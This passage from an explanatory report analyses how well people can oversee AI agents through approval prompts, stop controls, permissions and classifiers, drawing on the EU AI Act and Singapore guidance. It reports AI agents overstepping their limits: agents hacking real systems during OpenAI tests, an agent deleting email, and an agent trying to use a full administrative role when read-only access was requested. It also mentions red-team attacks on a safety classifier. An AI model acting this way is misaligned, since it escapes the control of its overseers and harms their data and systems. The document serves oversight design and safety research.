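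OpenAI also took time to stop the agents after it knew what had happened. It ended the active tests soon after investigating the alert, but did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family. An organisation that runs many copies of a model needs to know where they all are before it can claim it can stop them.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. It later ran its automatic review system on records of the incident and says the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew which incident to look for, and the June alert shows that a flag does not ensure that anyone stops the agent.

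Anthropic and Meta both reported similar problems in the following weeks, saying that their models had hacked real systems during tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The timing of these announcements does not show how long detection took, because a company may discover a breach well before announcing it.

### Measures that create time

If the time margin is negative, the designer can lengthen the time available instead of asking the person to be faster. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer actions that someone can still reverse, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message or moving a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it. The main options all have a price:

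| Measure | How it helps | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed execution | The person can cancel an action before it takes effect | Slower work | Actions that nobody checks during the delay |
| Undo | The person can reverse an action for a set period | Storage, and deleted data that stays on the system | Effects elsewhere, such as a message that someone has read |
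| Backups | The organisation can restore an earlier state | Storage, time to restore, and any work done since the last copy | Leaked information |
| Narrow permissions | The agent cannot take some harmful actions at all | Tasks that the agent cannot finish, and more requests to the user | Harm within the permissions it has |
| Automatic halts | The agent stops without waiting for a person | False alarms and half-finished work | Harm that the monitor does not recognise |

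Delays are cheap only if they are selective. Suppose that the system holds every action for 60 seconds, which gives the person who needs 45 seconds a margin of 15. An agent often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. A task of 200 actions that used to take about seven minutes could then take almost three and a half hours. If the system delays only irreversible actions, and these make up 0.8 percent of the total, the average extra wait is

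200 × 0.008 × 1 minute = 1.6 minutes

The system must then recognise irreversible actions in advance. It should also alert the person to each one, because otherwise the harmful message will still go out, only a minute later.

Being able to undo an agent's actions can give a person days to respond to a mistake instead of no time at all. If a mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the owner has 30 days to notice that an agent has deleted the wrong ones. Stopping the agent does not restore them, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing its effects when necessary, as well as for halting it. Reversing a mistake gets harder as later work comes to depend on it.

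Backups help only if the agent has no permission to delete them and the organisation keeps them for longer than it takes to notice the damage. OpenAI took nine days to connect an attack with its cause. A company that took as long but deleted its backups after seven days would have no clean copy left.

Permissions can limit how fast an agent acts as well as what it may do. If an email agent may delete only ten messages a minute, it deletes seven or eight in the 45 seconds before the person stops it. But a legitimate clean-up of 3,000 messages then takes five hours. Stricter permissions may also lead the agent to ask for access more often, which could bring back the approval fatigue the user was trying to escape.

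Automatic halts remove the human delay, but even a low rate of false alarms can cause frequent stops. A monitor that wrongly halts an agent once in 1,000 actions would stop one taking 30 actions a minute about every 33 minutes, and someone would have to restart it each time. People may then turn the monitor off. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, some truck drivers switch off their automatic braking assistant in certain situations and occasionally forget to switch it on again.

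A sudden halt can also do damage. In Perez's example, abruptly shutting down a chemical plant may release heat or pressure that the running process had kept under control. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records could leave some in the old database and some in the new one. A monitor that can slow, pause or isolate the agent before shutting it down gives designers a safer first step for uncertain cases.

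### The case for selective interruption

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. In its view, a user should be "in a position to intervene when it matters", which does not require approving every action. Someone who answers every prompt may have little attention left for the dangerous one, as the low catch rate among Anthropic's testers suggests. A user who watches the work as a whole may also notice when a series of steps that each looked reasonable has led the agent away from the task. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues intervened mainly when an agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task, and such departures are easier to see across several steps than in a single prompt.

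The rise in interruptions from 5 percent of turns to 9 percent among experienced users is weaker support than it seems. A user who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt, while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the rise would occur even if both objected equally often. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder interprets the same data to mean that experienced users give the agent more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

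Selective interruption is easiest to defend when harm builds up slowly or someone can reverse it. It cannot protect against an irreversible action that takes effect as soon as it appears. Many developers seem to want both kinds of supervision, since 65 percent of those Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Neither Anthropic nor Baumann and colleagues measured how often an interruption prevented harm. Researchers could measure this by planting the same harmless imitation of a dangerous action in two groups' sessions. One group would approve each step, and the other would do its usual work while watching a running agent. To compare the groups fairly, researchers should measure the share of each that stops the action before it would have taken effect. For the watchers, they should also record how many further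 actions the agent completes before it stops.

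## Writing a human oversight claim that can be checked

An approval prompt or a stop button gives a person the means to prevent harm. A safety assessment that relies on that person also has to show that they will use the prompt or button in time and on the right occasions. The EU's main legal requirement for human oversight of AI deals almost entirely with giving people the means to intervene.

### What the EU AI Act requires

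Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
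- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, and Article 14 does not require anyone to check for that.

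None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

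The rules apply to other systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without meeting Article 14.

An ordinary coding agent does not clearly belong to any of these groups. But the amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that conformity assessment bodies can apply to cover, so legislators evidently expected some high-risk systems to be agents.

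Article 14 requires providers to *enable* oversight. It sets no minimum catch rate, response time or test of the overseers. The word "effectively" gives a regulator some basis for asking whether the oversight works, but the article contains no criteria for deciding.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can observe whether people detect and correct the system's errors. The table extends their examples to each of the abilities in Article 14:

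| Ability | What a checklist might record | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | The person has completed a training course | The share of planted faults the person notices |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The person has received a warning about it | How often the person accepts a wrong output |
| Interpret the output | Instructions are available | Whether the person can explain what an action will do |
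| Override the output | There is an override option | The shares of wrong and correct outputs that the person overrides |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | The time from the start of the harm until the last action ends |

A checklist takes little effort and can show that an oversight claim is false, for example if the agent has no control for stopping it, but it cannot show that the claim is true. Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards as the best possible. The EU said that late technical standards were one reason for postponing the rules.

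The AI Act's provision on automation bias shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias and divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems. A provider can write a warning, but the deploying organisation usually decides how many outputs a person reviews in a day. Awareness may not help much. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

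### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore launched a framework from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on 22 January 2026 to guide organisations specifically in deploying AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes four parts. Organisations should limit an agent's powers in advance, define significant checkpoints that require a person's approval, apply technical controls such as baseline testing, and inform and train users.

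IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is closer to the problem of approval prompts than Article 14 is. The agency accepts that continuous oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. An organisation that follows the guidance would choose a few important decisions for human approval instead of asking about every command.

The announcement covers where to put the checkpoints, but not how often the person at a checkpoint must catch a dangerous action. Like Article 14, it calls for the means to intervene but mentions no measure of human performance. That may change, since the ministry called the framework a living document and said that guidelines for testing agents were in development. On 20 May 2026, IMDA added case studies, including examples of how organisations deal with automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance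 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they rest on an unchecked assumption that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively. The evidence suggested to him that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require.

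Green therefore argues that requiring a human check that does not work gives a false sense of security and legitimises flawed systems. A government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because an official will review its output, and neither the agency nor the vendor has to fix the algorithm or take full responsibility for its errors.

Green was writing about government algorithms, but something similar happened with the 737 MAX. The assumed pilot response supported a lower hazard rating, which let Boeing keep a system that one false sensor reading could activate. A company that gives a coding agent wide access because "a developer approves every command" may also be using an assumed human response to justify a riskier system.

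A good reply is that people's performance depends heavily on the task, which designers can change. Green himself discusses a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that there is room for improvement. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but Yan's volunteers, who saw each action described in plain language, stopped 59.6 percent of unwanted ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to wording alone, but they make it hard to argue that people simply cannot do the job.

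*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on a decision, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help explain why a particular safeguard failed. Summer Yue could see that her agent was deleting email but could not stop it from her phone. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse but may have lacked the understanding or the motivation.

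Article 14 also partly answers Green. It directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. A provider who followed it would not use a human reviewer to excuse a system that failed those requirements.

The reply shows that oversight can work, but it gives no reason to accept untested oversight. Green wants agencies to produce evidence for a proposed human check before they adopt an algorithm, and Langer and colleagues also want evidence that oversight is effective. The remaining dispute is over how often a human check would pass such a test. The low catch rate in Anthropic's study supports Green's scepticism for routine approval prompts, but there is too little evidence to tell for rare decisions that the system explains clearly.

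### The procedure

An assessor can put Green's demand into practice in nine steps. The first four come before any testing, so that nobody can redefine the danger or the right response to suit the results.

1. Name the harmful action. "Dangerous commands" is too broad, because people may refuse one kind and approve another. Anthropic grades harm on a scale from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a production database at 7 and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. A similar scale can help an assessor decide which harms need a separate claim.

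2. Name the cue. State what the person will see or hear, and whether it appears before the harm. Then check that it would look different if the action were safe. If a prompt shows the same text for a test database and a live one, careful reading won't help.

3. State the time available. For a running agent, this may be zero unless someone can undo the action. With an approval prompt the agent waits, so the claim should say what it does if nobody answers.

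4. Say who responds and what they must know. A job title is not enough. The claim should cover the person's training, knowledge of the system and authority to refuse, including when a refusal delays the work.

5. Test representative operators under a full load of prompts. They should be doing their usual work when they meet a harmless imitation of the dangerous action, and some should meet it late in a long session.

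6. Report missed dangers and wrongly refused safe actions. Anyone who answers too late or not at all has missed the danger. The report should give the number of people tested as well as the percentages.

7. Set a margin. Where time is short, this means allowing for slow responses and likely delays, as nuclear plants do. Where time is plentiful, the margin belongs on the catch rate, and the claim should use the low end of the plausible range.

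8. Say what happens if the person fails. The next protection should not depend on the same person noticing the same cue. If there is no other protection and the harm would be severe, the design has to change.

9. Retest when the product or its users change. The assessor should list in advance which changes call for a new test.

The margin in step 7 can be large. Suppose 9 of 60 developers refuse a planted command. The measured catch rate is 15 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 26 percent, so a cautious claim would use 8 percent. To claim with 95 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of developers would refuse the command, a tester needs to test 29 developers and have all of them refuse.

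Step 9 depends on good records. GAMA recommended that aircraft manufacturers document, trace and validate their assumptions about crews. For an agent, the record could link each catch rate to the model, the wording of the prompt, the agent's permissions and the group of users tested. If any of these changes, the assessor can see which claims are out of date.

A classifier that improves overall can still miss attacks that its earlier version caught. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's auto mode classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a new set of attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had caught. This is an improvement overall, but an organisation mainly concerned about attacks in that 2 percent would be worse off.

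Users also change which commands prompt them for approval. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic says that share was rising by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Under manual approval, commands that match a rule run without a prompt. A claim that relied on those prompts in June would have covered fewer commands by August, although nobody had changed the product.

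This procedure costs money. Langer and colleagues note that such tests require people trained in research methods, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. Small companies would find such testing hardest. They could save the most thorough tests for the most critical tasks, as GAMA suggested for aircraft. A company can also avoid the cost by claiming less. If it restricts the agent so that a missed prompt does little damage, it does not have to prove that people rarely miss prompts.

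### A coding agent with access to a production database

Suppose a company lets its developers use a coding agent that can reach a production database, which holds the live records that customers depend on. The harmful action is deleting or overwriting customer records without being asked. Suppose also that 10,000 sessions contain 20 commands that would do this.

With the catch rates from Anthropic's study, the number that would get past each check is:

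| Check | Calculation | Dangerous commands let through |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's approval | 20 × (1 − 0.136) | About 17 |
| Classifier | 20 × (1 − 0.890) | About 2 |
| Both | 20 × (1 − 0.896) | About 2 |

Before rounding, the classifier alone lets through 2.2 commands, and both checks together let through 2.1. At these rates, the developer's approval stops one more dangerous command in nearly 90,000 sessions.

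Two in 10,000 sessions may sound acceptable, but one could be enough to destroy the records. If each command has the same chance of getting past both checks, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − 0.896²⁰ ≈ 0.89

The company should therefore expect to lose records at some point, even with both checks in place.

The checks also stop safe work. If each session contains 30 commands, there are 300,000 in total. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of real actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 1,200 commands here, compared with the 18 dangerous ones it correctly blocked. This estimate is plausible because about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto included a block, though Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks were mistakes. Developers who found these interruptions tiresome might turn the classifier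 off.

These rates may not hold for the company's own developers, so that assumption also needs testing. The developers know the database and would suffer if it were lost, so they may do better than testers in an artificial environment. If they stopped 60 percent of dangerous commands, as Yan's volunteers roughly did with unwanted actions, about 8 would get past them instead of 17. The classifier may do worse than in the study if the danger lies in a script that the command runs rather than in the command itself. When Wu, Chen and colleagues independently tested such cases, 62.7 percent of dangerous tasks still ended in harm under auto mode. At that rate, 12 or 13 of the 20 commands would do damage. These studies measured different things, so the figures only roughly indicate how much the result could change.

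The figure of 20 dangerous commands is just as uncertain. A company knows about the commands that somebody refused and those that caused visible damage, but may never learn about the rest. Reviewing a random sample of sessions would be a slow way to estimate the number, because a sample of 500 would contain one of the 20 on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The company can't estimate it by planting dangerous commands either, because that only measures how often people catch them.

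The company can rely less on these estimates by limiting what the agent can do, because the database enforces the limits whether or not anyone recognises the danger. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 sessions need to change live records, and the agent has read-only access in the rest. If the dangerous commands were spread evenly, only one would occur in a session where it could do harm, and about 0.1 would get past both checks. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because sessions that need to change records are also more likely to produce a dangerous change.

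The agent must also be unable to widen its own access. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the attempt, but the company could remove the need for the classifier here by not letting the agent grant permissions.

The completed claim could look like this, with an invented test result:

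| Step | Entry for the production database |
|---|---|
| Harmful action | The agent deletes or overwrites customer records without a request to do so |
| Cue | A prompt that names the live database and gives the number of records the command would change |
| Time available | No limit before approval, because the agent waits. After approval, 30 days to restore lost records from backups |
| Who responds | The developer running the session, who must know what the task requires and may refuse without permission from a manager |
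| Test | 60 of the company's developers, each with one planted command during normal work, half of them after at least 50 prompts |
| Result | 9 refused the planted command. They also refused 1 percent of safe commands |
| Margin | The company counts on developers to stop 8 percent of dangerous commands |
| If the developer fails | The classifier may block the command. In most sessions the agent cannot change records, and it never has access to the backups |
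| Retest | After a new model, a change to the prompt or permissions, or the arrival of a new group of users, and at least once a year |

A company that filled in this table would have to admit that its developers provide little protection. The result is still useful, because the company would know to put its effort into permissions and backups. It could also try a clearer prompt and run the test again.

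The entry for time available needs the most care. Backups can restore deleted records, but they cannot undo harm that happens before the records are restored. If an application sends customers wrong bills because an agent overwrote their addresses, restoring the database a week later does not recall the bills. The company would need a separate claim for that harm, with a much shorter time available.

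### Signs of a weak claim

The claim that "the user can always intervene" describes a control but leaves out timing. To check it, a reader needs to know how long the harmful action takes to become irreversible and how long a representative user takes to notice and stop it.

Tests on expert staff alone show what people can do under favourable conditions. The engineers who built an agent know which commands are dangerous and may guess why they were asked to take part. Expertise can make a large difference. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved hidden defects more than three times as often as beginners. Tests on experts are still useful, because if experts fail a task, everyone else probably will too.

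A company may also offer its approval counts as proof of review. In the example, a log of 300,000 approval prompts would include the developer's name and the time of each answer. About 17 of the approvals would be for commands that could destroy customer records, but nothing in the log would distinguish them from the others. Response times can help a little, because someone who approves a long command in half a second has almost certainly not read it. A slow answer is weaker evidence, because the developer may have been doing something else.
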